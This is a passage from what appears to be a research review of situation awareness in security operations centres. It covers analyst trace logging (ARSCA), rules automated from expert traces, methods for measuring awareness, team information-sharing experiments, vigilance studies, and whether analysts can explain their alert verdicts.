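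The interviewees repeatedly asked for an interface that would work across these divisions. Tyworth and colleagues connect this with the sociological idea of a "boundary object", something that several groups all recognise but interpret differently. Their example is a workstation's system log. An administrator may see badly set user rights, a forensic analyst may find when malware arrived, and a policymaker may see legal liability. An AI system's written account of a case might also serve as a boundary object, but if it gave only the verdict, each of these readers would have little to work from.

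### One login, broken down

Goal-directed task analysis is a way to work out which facts the analyst in Leeds needed. The illustrative breakdown below divides the goal "decide whether this login is an intrusion" into three decisions and lists the awareness requirements for each at Endsley's three levels. The last column marks whether a tool can supply the requirement as data or whether meeting it takes human understanding.

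| Decision | Level | Awareness requirement | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the clerk make this login? | Perception | Time, address, device and login method, next to the clerk's past logins | Tool |
| | Perception | The clerk's own answer, through a channel an intruder does not control | Analyst |
| | Comprehension | Whether the differences point to a traveller or to a stolen password | Analyst |
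| | Projection | What the clerk would normally do next, so that a departure from it stands out | Tool and analyst |
| Does the activity since the login fit the clerk's job? | Perception | Files opened, settings changed, messages sent | Tool |
| | Comprehension | Whether downloading all the staff's bank details is payroll work or theft | Analyst |
| | Projection | Which systems the account can reach, and which of them an intruder would want | Tool and analyst |
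| Is the evidence good enough to decide now? | Perception | Which logs the search covered, and which were missing or late | Tool |
| | Comprehension | Whether a missing log could reverse the verdict | Analyst |
| | Projection | What harm could follow in the time it takes to reach the clerk | Analyst |

The division of work between tool and analyst only roughly follows the levels. Tools supply most of the perception, but not the clerk's answer. Software could send the clerk a message, but if the intruder controls the clerk's mailbox, the intruder will reply. For projection, a tool can list every system the account is allowed to use, which few analysts could do from memory, but recognising that the supplier payments matter more than the canteen bookings still takes some knowledge of the hospital.

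The rows marked "analyst" are open to dispute. An AI assistant could easily write a sentence for each of them, such as "the download is consistent with month-end payroll". That would meet the requirement on the technological view, but on the cognitive view the analyst would also have to understand why the sentence was true, or notice that it was false because it was only the 12th of the month. Some of these rows will also change category. For example, if the hospital connects its payroll calendar to the SIEM, the date of the payroll run becomes data. The assistant has no access to facts that nobody has written down, such as the hospital moving its payroll to an outside firm last week, and the analyst may not learn them either unless someone thinks to phone.

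An analyst with two minutes cannot check all ten rows. The rows worth checking are probably those that could each change the verdict from "benign" to "malicious" on their own. Here, those are the date the leave ended, the download and any missing logs. Designers can therefore start from the full list of requirements, but the review screen should show much less than the list contains.

*The awareness of operators* lists awareness requirements from a working SOC, based on documents, incident reports, interviews and observation of real incidents. It sets out a hierarchy of goals, the decisions operators make during escalated incidents and the awareness those decisions require. Operators prioritised goals and used information differently in network and security incidents, so a single list of requirements may need different weights for each. The paper also covers which parts of awareness a SOC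 might automate. It is less useful for triage, where an assistant like the one in Leeds would work, because it deals with incidents that have already been escalated.

### Define it, measure it, test whether it matters

Gutzwiller and co-authors returned to the subject in *Gaps and opportunities in situational awareness for cybersecurity* (2020), a field note based on existing research, a recent literature review and their own observations. They called on researchers to find out what cyber situation awareness is from the operators' point of view, then measure it, and then learn whether it makes a meaningful difference to security and whether any tool or method improves it.

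The order matters, as it did in 2016, because a measure built without the operators' point of view may test knowledge that nobody uses, and without a measure researchers cannot tell whether a tool has changed anyone's awareness. Progress on the definition has been slow. *The awareness of operators* appeared four years after the field note, and its abstract still describes a shortage of in-depth studies.

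In 2016 Gutzwiller and colleagues expected awareness to be paramount, but in the field note they treat its effect as still to be shown. Awareness might rise without changing how many attacks a SOC stops, perhaps because analysts lack the authority to act on what they know. Or a tool might improve a SOC's results while its analysts understand less, and a SOC that counted only correct verdicts would not notice until the tool failed.

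Karunasingha and colleagues conclude that richer awareness information does not necessarily lead to better validation of alerts, and they recommend adding it only for alerts that need it. They used software to rank alerts from recordings of simulated attacks, supplied by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and measured how near the top of the list the real attack alerts came. Adding the graph of causally linked events helped considerably. Compared with simpler ranking methods, theirs raised the share of attack alerts in the top five by up to 75 percentage points on one set of recordings and up to 28.6 on another. Adding projected activity over the next 40 minutes moved the average attack alert on the first set from 22nd place to between eighth and ninth, but the benefit varied with how far ahead activity was projected. Because software did the ranking, it remains unclear whether an analyst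 with the same graph would judge the alerts any better.

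## Recording analysts' reasoning while they work

Interviews depend on what analysts remember, and questions asked during the work interrupt it. *An Integrated Computer-Aided Cognitive Task Analysis Method for Tracing Cyber-Attack Analysis Processes* (Zhong, Yen and colleagues, 2015) describes software meant to avoid both problems by logging what analysts do and letting them add short notes. The team, from Pennsylvania State University and the US Army Research Laboratory, wanted to see how an analyst gets from many alerts to a conclusion, in finer detail than interviews had provided.

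Simulated data let the researchers avoid the secrecy that hampers interview studies. They also rejected having analysts think aloud, because they expected it to distract the analysts enough to affect their performance.

### A log with notes attached

The program, called ARSCA, shows analysts a set of alerts and firewall logs, which list the connections a firewall allowed or refused. Analysts can search and filter this data and select the entries that look suspicious. ARSCA automatically records each action and stores each selection as an observation. Analysts can also type in a hypothesis about what is going on, which ARSCA links to the observation that prompted it.

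Zhong and colleagues define eleven types of operation. Some deal with data, such as browsing, filtering and selecting. Others deal with hypotheses, which an analyst can create, reword, confirm, deny or set aside for another. A trace is a list of operations in order of time:

trace = (p₁, …, pₙ), where pᵢ = (tᵢ, opᵢ(I, Cᵢ))

Here tᵢ is the time and opᵢ is the operation. I is the action, observation or hypothesis the operation concerns, and Cᵢ is the set of links between I and earlier items. The links show which suspicion an analyst was following up with a search, which a plain log of searches would not. To check ARSCA, the team carried out 126 operations while a keystroke recorder ran. ARSCA described the operations correctly, and its times typically matched the recorder's to within a second.

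Analysts write each note while the evidence is in front of them, so they don't have to reconstruct their reasoning later, when they know how the case ended. ARSCA also never interrupts them with questions, but it misses any idea they don't type.

ARSCA may also change the reasoning it records. It displays the analyst's earlier hypotheses next to the evidence for them, which Zhong and colleagues expected to help people reflect and organise their thoughts. If it does, the traces may be tidier than the same analysts' reasoning would be in an ordinary SIEM. Everyone in the experiment used ARSCA, so the size of any effect can't be measured.

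### Ten minutes of a simulated attack

Thirteen full-time professional analysts and seventeen doctoral students specialising in cyber security took part. After a tutorial and a quiz on the software, they had up to an hour to find attacks in a set of network data. They then answered questions about what they had found and how.

The data came from a simulated 40-hour attack on an organisation with about 5,000 machines, created for a 2012 competition for designers of visual analysis tools. The full set had 23.7 million firewall entries and 35,948 alerts. The team extracted a critical ten minutes, which contained 115,524 firewall entries and 239 alerts.

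Those ten minutes contained three attack events. Some of the organisation's workstations were communicating with outside servers over IRC, an old chat system that an intruder can use to send orders to a botnet (a group of hijacked machines). The firewall also blocked attempts to send data out by FTP, a file-transfer service. Finally, data left through SSH, an encrypted remote-login service that can also carry files.

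The participants knew that their job was to find attacks, and the team had picked the ten minutes because they contained some. A working analyst, whose queue is mostly false alarms, can't assume there is an attack to find. The traces are therefore better evidence of how people follow up an attack than of how they decide whether an alert deserves attention.

The traces contained 151 items that ARSCA captured automatically and 180 that participants reported themselves. The published averages of 5.59 and 6.67 items per trace fit 27 traces rather than the 30 the team collected. Either way, a trace had about a dozen entries. For someone who used the full hour, entries averaged about one every five minutes, so a good deal of thinking must have gone unrecorded.

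To check whether the traces had captured what mattered, Zhong and colleagues divided the participants' written answers into 318 themes and found all but five of them in the traces. The five were background knowledge, such as which ports attackers commonly use, or unstated assumptions about the network's rules. This is a good result, but weaker than it looks, because the notes and the answers both depend on what the same person chose to put into words. A habit that the analyst never verbalised would be missing from both. The five missing themes also involve the kind of knowledge that an analyst needs for comprehension.

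### One analyst's trace

The most fully described trace comes from a professional known as P1, who found all three attack events. The table covers the published part of this trace. The last column gives this report's classification of the entries by Endsley's levels, which Zhong and colleagues did not assign to individual entries.

| Step | Operation | What P1 looked at or concluded | Awareness it gives evidence of |
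|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Browse | The list of alerts | None yet |
| 2 | Select | Many alerts about IRC connections | Perception |
| 3 | New hypothesis | The connections break network policy and need investigating | Comprehension |
| 4 | Filter | Alerts involving port 6667 | Comprehension, but only by inference |
| 5 | Select | The alerts that the filter returned | Perception |
| 6 | New hypothesis | A botnet is receiving orders over IRC | Comprehension |
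| 7 | New hypothesis | The IRC alerts are false | Comprehension, as a rival explanation |
| 8 | Filter | Firewall entries with source port 6667 | None directly; a test of step 6 |
| 9 | Select | Connections between inside and outside addresses | Perception |
| 10 | New hypothesis | IRC communication confirmed | Comprehension |

The log does not record why P1 chose port 6667 at step 4. The researchers inferred that P1 recognised it as a usual port for IRC, and P1 confirmed this when they went through the trace together afterwards. They did not do this with anyone else, so their interpretations of the other 29 traces remain unchecked.

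At steps 6 and 7, P1 recorded two competing explanations, then looked for evidence in a second source. This is good practice, but the firewall entries show only that the connections took place, and employees using a forbidden chat program could leave similar entries. Another participant's final answer kept both possibilities open, calling the traffic "a policy violation or malware C2 [command and control] communication". A colleague reading P1's full trace could notice that the firewall entries don't settle which explanation is right, but could not tell this from the last line alone.

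P1 also noted a possible malware attack on DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, and wrote that it needed "further exploration". P1 then went back to the IRC connections and never returned to the DNS hypothesis. In the interview, P1 explained that on second thoughts the idea had not seemed serious. ARSCA had no record of this because P1 had not marked the hypothesis as denied. A reader of the trace therefore could not tell whether P1 had rejected the idea or forgotten it, and would have reason to reopen the case only if P1 had forgotten it.

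### What stronger analysts did

Comparing traces with the ground truth could show what separates good analysts from weak ones. Zhong and colleagues had the ground truth, but their paper contains no scores, and they left comparing experts with novices for later work. The paper therefore has no figures on whether the professionals did better than the students or which habits went with finding more attacks, though it does describe strategies that worked.

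The team described three of these strategies in a chapter of *Theory and Models for Cyber Situation Awareness* (Liu, Jajodia and Wang, 2017). The most common was to narrow the data down gradually. One analyst filtered for incoming external connections, noticed that many used port 6667, and added that port to the filter. P1 followed a cue, port 6667, from the alerts into the firewall logs.

One professional, P8, reasoned from one event to what was likely to follow. After confirming the IRC traffic, P8 noted that the hijacked machines might launch attacks and that this needed checking. P8 filtered the firewall logs for port 21 (FTP) and found that the firewall had refused the connections. Expecting the machines to try to connect another way, P8 then filtered for port 22 (SSH) and found three successful connections.

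P8's note is the clearest sign of projection in the published traces, because P8 makes a prediction in it and tests that prediction in the next searches. The prediction also seems to have helped P8 find the three SSH connections, which would hardly stand out among 115,524 firewall entries to someone looking for large groups of similar traffic. However, P8 may simply have been working through a familiar list, since the researchers also inferred that P8 knew ports 21, 22 and 25 as ones that botnets often use. A trace from someone who confirmed the IRC traffic and then missed the SSH connections would help show what made the difference, but the researchers did not publish one.

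### From a trace to an automatic filter

Zhong, Yen and colleagues then used the traces to automate part of triage. In *Automate Cybersecurity Data Triage by Leveraging Human Analysts' Cognitive Process* (2016), they extracted rules from the traces and built a state machine, a program that moves from one state to the next when a specified event occurs. SIEMs already used rules to connect related events, but experts had to write them by hand. The team thought extracting rules from traces could be orders of magnitude cheaper.

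P8's trace can illustrate the idea in simplified form. The first step is to reduce each search to its conditions and result, which gives three patterns: an IRC connection to an outside address, a refused FTP connection and a successful SSH connection. The next step is to put them in order and require that all three involve the same internal machine. When a workstation makes an IRC connection, the program marks it as suspect and checks for a refused FTP connection, then a successful SSH connection. If both follow, it groups all the entries into one case of suspected data theft. P8 needed several searches to find this sequence once, but the program can look for it on every machine.

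According to Penn State's *New tool could reduce security analysts' workloads by automating data triage*, the researchers built state machines from 394 operations by 29 professional analysts. They ran these state machines on more than 23 million firewall entries and 35,000 alerts, collected over 48 hours from a network of 5,000 machines. Zhong, Yen and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning From Experts' Experience* that the program could process large amounts of data within minutes.

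Its accuracy is harder to judge. The 2019 abstract calls the false-alarm rate "satisfactory" but gives no number. Wrongly flagging even 0.1 per cent of the firewall entries would produce 23,000 false alarms in two days. The 2016 abstract says the team calculated false-alarm and missed-attack rates but does not give them.

The test may also have been easy. The amounts of data closely match those in the full competition set from which the team had taken their ten minutes of data. If it was the same set, the program was searching for an attack that the analysts had already studied, on the same simulated network. It is also unclear how expert the people whose work supplied the rules were. The 2015 paper reports 13 professionals and 17 students, while later accounts refer to 29 or 30 professionals.

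This kind of automation is now mostly obsolete. A state machine recognises only the sequences that someone has built into it, whereas an AI agent chooses its next query based on what it has just found. The agent can read a log in an unfamiliar format, or search a port that no analyst in the experiment thought of. Researchers now also use state machines to study the agents themselves. *Automata from agent traces* (Cho et al., 2026) condenses collections of agents' traces into machines of 7 to 43 states and uses them to predict an agent's next step and its failures.

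### Whether copying the steps copies the understanding

The steps may be enough for familiar attacks. Kersten and colleagues found that analysts judged alerts more accurately when they followed a set order of checks, and a junior analyst could search P8's three ports successfully without knowing why they matter. Peng Liu, one of the researchers, similarly limited his claim for the state machines to familiar attacks. In Penn State's account, he says finding an attack path is repetitive when analysts have dealt with the same type of attack before, and automating it would leave them more time for attacks that nobody has seen.

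The same steps can fail if the attack changes slightly. Suppose that after the firewall refuses FTP, the intruder uploads the data to a file-sharing website over port 443, which carries ordinary secure web traffic. The illustrative rule looks only for an SSH connection at this point, so it misses the theft. If P8 had reasoned that a blocked intruder would look for another way out, that reasoning would also suggest checking for large outgoing transfers on any port, whereas P8 would probably miss the upload if working through a memorised list. Both accounts fit the original trace because they lead to the same searches in the same order, so a program that learns only from the searches has no way to distinguish them.

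The typed notes contain some of the missing reasoning, but they are hard to use. The researchers also designed a system to help junior analysts by retrieving experienced analysts' traces from similar situations. As the 2017 chapter explains, it compares the suspicious events in two traces:

similarity = events in both traces ÷ events in either trace

If a junior analyst has marked four events and a stored trace contains five, with three in common, the similarity is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. The formula leaves out hypotheses, so a junior analyst who suspects a botnet would get the same suggestions as one who thinks the alerts are false, if both had marked the same events. The researchers suggested adding hypotheses later, and had not yet tested whether the system helped junior analysts.

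Traces can also preserve mistakes. Zhong and colleagues give the invented example of Alice, who sees alerts about attempted attacks on a DNS server and suspects an intrusion. She later finds botnet traffic and reports the first attack as a step towards the second, without enough evidence to connect them. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, or relying too heavily on one's first finding. A program that learned from Alice's trace could turn this unsupported link into a rule. If several analysts made the same mistake, the rule would look better supported than it was.

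There is no expert trace to copy for a wholly new kind of attack. In the opening chapter of the 2017 book, Liu and colleagues observe that operations centres rely heavily on people to work out, during such an attack, which tools to use on which data. In *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense*, a report by a NATO research team, Lange, Kott and colleagues (2017) argue that detection of new attacks would benefit greatly from modelling what a hypothetical attack would leave behind in the data. This requires knowledge of how attacks work, which a list of past searches does not supply. If a SOC taught the people who supervise automated triage only the recorded steps, they would tend to miss the same attacks as a filter built from those steps, so they would be poorly placed to catch its errors.

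## Measuring awareness in simulated cyber defence

A trace records what analysts looked at and wrote down, but it doesn't show how much of the situation they understood. Researchers measure that understanding by showing people a simulated attack and testing what they know about it. Gutzwiller and co-authors called for this kind of measurement in 2020.

### Four ways to score awareness

The best-known way to test whether a defender knows what is happening in a simulated network is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in aviation research in the 1980s. The researcher stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions at all three levels of situation awareness. For example, if an intruder has taken over the mail server and is copying files from it to a workstation, the researcher asks which machines the intruder controls,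 what the intruder is after, and which machine is likely to be next. The score is the share of the defender's answers that match the simulator's records.

Pausing the simulation to ask questions interrupts the work, and the questions may draw the defender's attention to things they would otherwise have ignored. Because the screens are blank during the questions, the method also rewards memory. An analyst who didn't memorise the mail server's connections because they could look them up in five seconds gets no credit.

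A second approach, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the screens on. The researcher asks one question at a time during the task and measures how long the answer takes, assuming that people answer quickly if they know the fact or know where to find it. The method fits the view that awareness is spread across people and tools. However, answering adds to the analyst's workload, and a slow answer may only mean that the analyst was busy.

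Self-rating is much cheaper. In the short form of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, people rate three things after the task, typically from 1 to 7: how much the situation demanded of their attention, how much attention they had to give, and how well they understood what was going on. The score is:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Someone who rates understanding at 6, demand at 5 and supply at 4 scores 5. A SOC could use this measure on an ordinary working day because it needs no ground truth. But people can't rate what they haven't noticed. A defender who has missed the intruder sees a quiet network and may sincerely report high understanding.

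Finally, researchers can infer awareness from performance, such as the number of attacks a person finds. Performance matters to a SOC, but a correct verdict can be a lucky guess, which is one reason to ask for an explanation as well. Such a score also cannot show whether awareness improves performance.

All of these measures except self-rating require knowing the correct answers. *Team-based cyber defense analysis* (Champion, Rajivan and colleagues, 2012) states that ground truth is available only in simulated situations. A working SOC's records list only the attacks that somebody found, so they can't be used to check an analyst's answer to "How many machines has an intruder taken over?" In a simulation, the organisers know the answer because they planned the attack.

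### A network to walk around in

In *A 3D mixed reality visualization of network topology and activity*, Ask, Kullman and colleagues (2023) tested whether people understand an attack better when they can walk around a model of the network. They recruited 22 cadets from the Norwegian armed forces' cyber academy, aged 22 or 23 on average, and put them in pairs. Six pairs wore headsets running software Kullman had developed, which made the network appear in the room around them (mixed reality). Cubes represented machines, and lines joined the ones that had exchanged traffic. The other five pairs had a paper diagram and Arkime, a program for examining recorded traffic, which drew the same machines and connections as a flat graph.

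The traffic came from Locked Shields 2022, a NATO exercise in which a red team attacks networks that blue teams defend. One cadet in each pair listened to a three-and-a-half-minute recording about the network, then explained the network to the other. The pairs then had 40 minutes to look first for the five attacking machines with the most traffic to the defended network, and then for up to five defended machines that the attackers had probably used to move further inside (lateral movement). Afterwards, each cadet answered questions alone but could consult the pair's notes.

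In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the display had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

| Measure | Mixed reality (12 cadets) | Conventional display (10 cadets) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct network diagram out of four | 4 of 12 | 9 of 10 | 0.009 |
| Attacking machines correctly named | 4.0 | 0.9 | below 0.001 |
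| Parts of the network recognised as under attack, out of five | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.003 |
| Accuracy in describing the activity, from 0 to 1 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy in naming the type of incident, from 0 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.098 |
| Relevance of suggested actions, from 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Machines used for lateral movement, correctly named | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.055 |

The conventional group had an advantage on the first measure because the diagrams resembled the one they had on paper. The researchers had planned a matching test in three dimensions but ran out of time.

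The attackers that cadets with headsets named correctly accounted for 48,583 sessions on average, against 57 for those the Arkime group named correctly. This result is striking because cadets using Arkime could point at a connection and read exactly how many sessions it had carried, whereas those with headsets could judge only by the brightness of the lines. Ask and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which the experiment tested: a single visual cue may have left the cadets more mental capacity, or walking among objects in fixed places may have helped them remember.

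Another possible explanation is that the question asked for the busiest connections, and the headset showed those as the brightest lines in the room. Arkime also marked busy connections, using thicker lines, but these may have been harder to pick out. The researchers wonder whether brightness would distract people looking for the attackers with the least traffic. This matters because many intruders try to be inconspicuous. The three SSH connections that analyst P8 found would presumably have been among the faintest lines.

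Some of the other measures are weaker than they look. All five parts of the network were under attack, so a cadet who ticked every box without looking would have got full marks. The experiment also hardly tested projection, because the researchers inferred how cadets expected the situation to develop from the actions they suggested, and a person can recommend disconnecting a machine without predicting anything.

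On the diagram question, both groups' average confidence was close to their accuracy. In the headset group, 33 per cent answered correctly and confidence averaged only 42 per cent, despite the impressive display. In the Arkime group, 90 per cent answered correctly and confidence averaged 85 per cent. The headset group's confidence matched its performance less well on lateral movement, where it averaged 57 per cent although the cadets correctly named only 1.3 machines on average. These group averages don't show whether individual cadets knew when they were wrong.

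Observers also counted the types of remark that pairs made to each other. During the search for attackers, pairs with headsets checked each other's understanding more often and discussed progress less often (for example, "How many hosts have we found now?"). Cadets in pairs that talked more about progress named fewer attackers correctly. Ask and colleagues take this as a sign that the headset may make communication more efficient. But trouble finding the attackers could equally cause the talk about progress, since a pair that can't find them will keep asking how many are left. Each display also had a different observer, which could have affected the comparison, although the two observers agreed well on the one pair they both scored.

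The statistical tests treat the 22 cadets as independent, but the cadets worked in eleven pairs, and partners searched together and answered from the same notes. The p-values are therefore probably too low. The difference in attackers named is so large that it would likely remain significant in an analysis by pair, but the difference in describing the activity (p = 0.045) might not.

Finally, the cadets chose whether to cut the whole network off from outside, disconnect parts of it, attack the attackers' machines, or start incident response on selected machines. Twenty of the 22 chose incident response, so the better-informed group made no better decision. Ask and colleagues suggest that shared training or the small sample may explain this. The question was also too coarse to show much, because it didn't ask which machines to select. The Arkime group had named an average of only 0.3 machines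 each as used for lateral movement, counting both right and wrong answers, so most of them would have had little idea where to start.

### Feeling informed and being informed

In *Neurophysiological and emotional influences on team communication and metacognitive cyber situational awareness*, Ask, Knox and colleagues (2023) followed 36 cadets from the same academy through three days of an exercise. The cadets worked in six teams, investigating a break-in from eight in the morning until ten at night each day. Every morning they predicted, as a percentage, how well they and their team would do. Every evening they answered four questions: how far the attack had got, how critical the affected system was, how severe the attack was and how urgent it was to act.

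The 32 cadets in the analysis answered 23 per cent of the questions correctly. The share rose from 10 per cent on the first day, when they were still installing sensors, to 33 per cent on the third. The marking was strict because, on a scale from 1 to 7, only 7 counted as correct for severity and only 6 for how critical the system was. A cadet who rated the severity at 6 therefore scored the same as one who rated it at 1 or left the question blank. Even in an exercise, part of the answer key can be the organisers' opinion, and a low score may partly mean that the cadets used the scale differently.

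To measure how well the cadets judged themselves, Ask and colleagues compared the two percentages:

error in self-judgement = (score − prediction)² ÷ 100

A cadet who predicted 75 and scored 25 would have an error of 25. One who predicted zero and scored zero would have no error, despite knowing nothing about the attack. The measure is therefore useful for detecting misplaced confidence, but it does not measure awareness.

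Cadets in a better mood predicted that they would do better, but did not score significantly higher. Those who rated their team as more successful tended to belong to teams with lower tested awareness (p = 0.033), which fits the worry that confident people may be less aware than they think. The evidence is weak, because the relationship appeared only when the researchers left out the question about how far the attack had got, and it was no longer significant in a regression (p = 0.102). The 32 data points also come from only six teams, and every member of a team has the same team score.

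The ratings and the test also covered different things. A team might rightly feel it had succeeded because it installed its sensors and divided up the work sensibly, yet still misjudge how severe the attack was. Anyone who uses self-ratings to check whether analysts understand a case would need to ask about that case specifically.

The study also recorded the cadets' heart rates at rest. Cadets with more variation in the time between beats, which the researchers use as an indirect sign of mental control, reported that team communication was less demanding (p = 0.006). The researchers interpret this to mean that these cadets placed fewer demands on their teammates. But the questionnaire recorded how demanding each cadet found the communication, and teammates might have rated it differently.

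### What only one person has seen

Teams can also fail to share what their members know. Champion and colleagues found that analysts had problems with team structure, communication and information overload, and saw similar problems in a pilot study with a simulation called CyberCog. *CyberCog* (Rajivan, 2011) presents the simulation as a way to measure both individual and team awareness. Three people classify simulated alerts as benign or suspicious, using logs, a list of users and a database of software weaknesses. The alerts leave out technical jargon so people outside the field can take part.

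Rajivan later used a simplified version to study information pooling bias, the tendency of groups to discuss what most members already know and neglect what only one of them knows. Psychologists had already found this bias in juries and in medical and military teams. *Information Pooling Bias in Collaborative Cyber Forensics* (Rajivan, 2014) describes an experiment with 30 teams of three, recruited around a university and given brief training.

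Each person received eight attack reports. Four described attacks that at least one teammate had also seen. Two were fragments of larger attacks, and each teammate held a different fragment. For instance, one person might have a report of a deceptive email, another a report of an unusual login and the third a report of a large transfer, none of which looks important until someone connects them. The last two reports described unrelated incidents. Team members read their reports for 10 minutes, then had 25 minutes to discuss them and identify the large attacks.

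In the first round, 63 per cent of mentions concerned attacks that several members had seen, and only 16 per cent concerned the fragments. *Information pooling bias in collaborative security incident correlation* (2018), a journal article on the experiment, reports that teams were three times more likely to discuss commonly known incidents. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the bias, because more people held the shared reports. If every member had read out all eight reports once, half the mentions would have been of shared attacks and a quarter of fragments, a ratio of two to one. The teams did worse than that, and much worse than the task required, since the fragments most needed discussing.

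Rajivan thinks people find it easier to talk about events they have already made sense of than about a report that fits nothing else they know. Workplaces may add to this bias by rewarding analysts for the attacks they find individually, which gives them a reason to keep information to themselves. The volunteers showed the bias even without that incentive.

For the second round, ten teams kept the presentation slides they had used before, ten switched to a wiki, and ten used a display Rajivan had designed. The display showed everyone's reports as cards, drew lines between those that might be connected, and faded out cards the team had already discussed at length. Fragments made up 30 per cent of mentions in the teams with this display, against 19 per cent with slides and 17 per cent with the wiki. These teams identified 3.7 of the fragment attacks on average, compared with 1.8 for slides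 and 0.8 for the wiki. All three groups did about equally well on the attacks that several members had seen.

Just giving people somewhere to share reports, as the wiki did, didn't help. But Rajivan had drawn the connecting lines by hand from the script of the attacks, so the experiment shows that people use correct links well when someone supplies them. It didn't test whether software could find those links in real data. If an AI assistant drew the lines instead, some would be wrong, and a convincing wrong line might distract a team from the fragments it needs to discuss.

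Differences within a team can be useful if its members talk to each other. In an earlier experiment that Rajivan describes, participants had different training and could pass unfamiliar alerts to one another. Participants organised as a team judged new and difficult alerts better than those who worked as a looser group.

### An hour at the screen

Researchers measure how attention fades over a long watch by performance alone. Guidetti and colleagues review an experiment by Sawyer and co-authors in which people watched lines of network traffic and looked for any new line whose addresses and port numbers matched those of a line already on the screen. New lines arrived at either 8 or 16 a minute, and either 5 or 20 per cent of them were matches.

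Detection fell by about 15 per cent on average. It was worst for rare signals at the fast rate, where people were catching only 44 per cent by the end, compared with around 78 per cent in the other three combinations. Detection of common signals at the fast rate barely changed. The review calls the share of signals "signal salience", but that share measures how common the signals were, not how clearly they stood out.

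Even the rare signals were frequent by a SOC's standards. At 16 events a minute, 5 per cent comes to 48 signals an hour, whereas NCSA could go months without a known successful attack. The experiment suggests that performance is worst when signals are rare and events come quickly, and in real work signals are rarer and events come faster than in the laboratory. The experiment can't show how far detection would fall at the real rate. Analysts also investigate alerts, talk to colleagues and take breaks, all of which might slow the decline.

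Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, had 25 Australian analysts and trainees work across three screens for an hour at a time. They watched the left screen for flickering icons that meant someone had touched a decoy file, rated the priority of alerts on the centre screen, and used the right screen to report any address that had set off too many alerts. Everyone did the task twice, once with the difficulty rising throughout the hour and once with it fixed at its maximum.

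When the difficulty rose during the session, correct detections fell by nearly one percentage point every two minutes, and 24 of the 25 participants got worse. When the task was at its hardest from the start, 24 of the 25 improved. The researchers conclude that the test is valid because performance declined in the first case and depended on the difficulty. But people usually do worse when a task becomes harder, whether or not their attention has faded. By the end of the session with rising difficulty, the icons flickered 48 times a second, close to the limit of what people can see, so eyesight may explain some of the misses.

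The session with constant difficulty is the better test of whether attention fades, and participants improved during it, perhaps because they were still learning the task. An hour of varied and demanding work may therefore be less of a problem than an hour spent waiting for a rare signal. Supervising an AI assistant could then be harder than triage if the analyst mostly clicks "approve". Neither experiment tested such supervision or lasted close to a full shift.

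### Whether awareness improves defence

Researchers have mostly assumed that higher measured awareness leads to better defence. In the mixed-reality experiment, the cadets examined traffic from an exercise that was already over, so they could not have stopped an attack. The cadets in the three-day exercise investigated a break-in as it developed, but the study included no separate measure of how well they defended the network.

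Rajivan's experiment comes closest to linking awareness with less harm to a network, but it only links a pattern of conversation to detection. In the first round, when all the teams used the same slides, those that devoted more of their discussion to the fragments identified more attacks. The correlation was modest (0.38, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). Teams that happened to spot a connection may also have talked more about the fragments as a result.

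It is reasonable, up to a point, to assume that greater awareness improves defence, because a defender who doesn't know that the mail server is compromised will clean it only by luck. Nobody has shown how much defenders gain by knowing more than the essentials, or which facts make the difference. A display that raises a defender's score from two parts of the network to four may help a great deal or not at all, depending on whether the defender acts differently as a result.

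A better test would use a simulated attack that responds to what the defenders do. The researcher would pause it to ask the defenders questions, and separately measure how long the intruder kept control, how much data got out and how many harmless machines the defenders disconnected. The researcher would need to compare people who used the same display, so that the effect of a better display wasn't mistaken for the effect of better awareness. The test could also include an AI assistant that gives wrong verdicts on a few known cases. If analysts who answered more questions correctly also caught more of those errors, that would be direct evidence that awareness helps people oversee the assistant.

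## Analysts who reach the right verdict and cannot explain it

Having analysts judge real alerts and then explain their reasons is a simpler check than the formal measures of awareness. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, did this with twelve full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe. The analysts usually got the verdict right, but most of their explanations were wrong or too vague to use.

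### Six cases in thirty minutes

The researchers used six cases that the SOC's ordinary detection rules had flagged some weeks earlier. They contained 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events in total. Two researchers picked them, one who knew the SOC's operations and an outsider who checked the choice. They wanted a range of causes and difficulty, so the cases are not a random sample of the SOC's queue. The ground truth came from the SOC's incident records and its asset database, which lists each machine's role and owner. According to these sources, four cases were false alarms and two were real.

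In April 2025 the analysts worked through the six cases with their normal tools and data access. They had 30 minutes in total and could not talk to each other or use AI, which was not part of the SOC's routine. They judged each case a true or false alarm and typed a reason in their own words. The researchers asked them to be as specific as possible and did not say how many were true alarms.

Three reviewers graded the analysts' explanations. One had inside information about the SOC. Another was a security researcher who had worked in a different SOC and read the German answers using machine translation. The third, also a security researcher, had only the written descriptions of the cases. An explanation normally counted if it showed that the analyst understood why the alert was true or false, or if it would help another analyst. Explanations for wrong verdicts never counted, and the researchers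 who read them found none that were valid.

The reviewers agreed on 82 per cent of the grades. The first two reviewers settled the rest, and the one with inside information made the final decision. Both had also helped select the cases, so the grading was not independent of the design.

### What the percentages count

Twelve analysts each judged six cases, and 60 of their 72 verdicts were right (83 per cent). Moosmann and colleagues report a valid explanation for 22 of these right verdicts, which is 37 per cent of them and 31 per cent of all decisions. Their abstract gives 39 per cent because it excludes three right verdicts that came with no explanation. Their case-by-case results add up to 23 valid explanations, not 22, which barely changes the percentages.

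| Case | Ground truth | Right verdicts, out of 12 | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for weaknesses | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allowed | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Machine trying to reach a malware control server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | False alarm, but see below | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated WiFi traffic mistaken for an attack | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
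| Malicious script in quarantine | Real | 10 | 4 |

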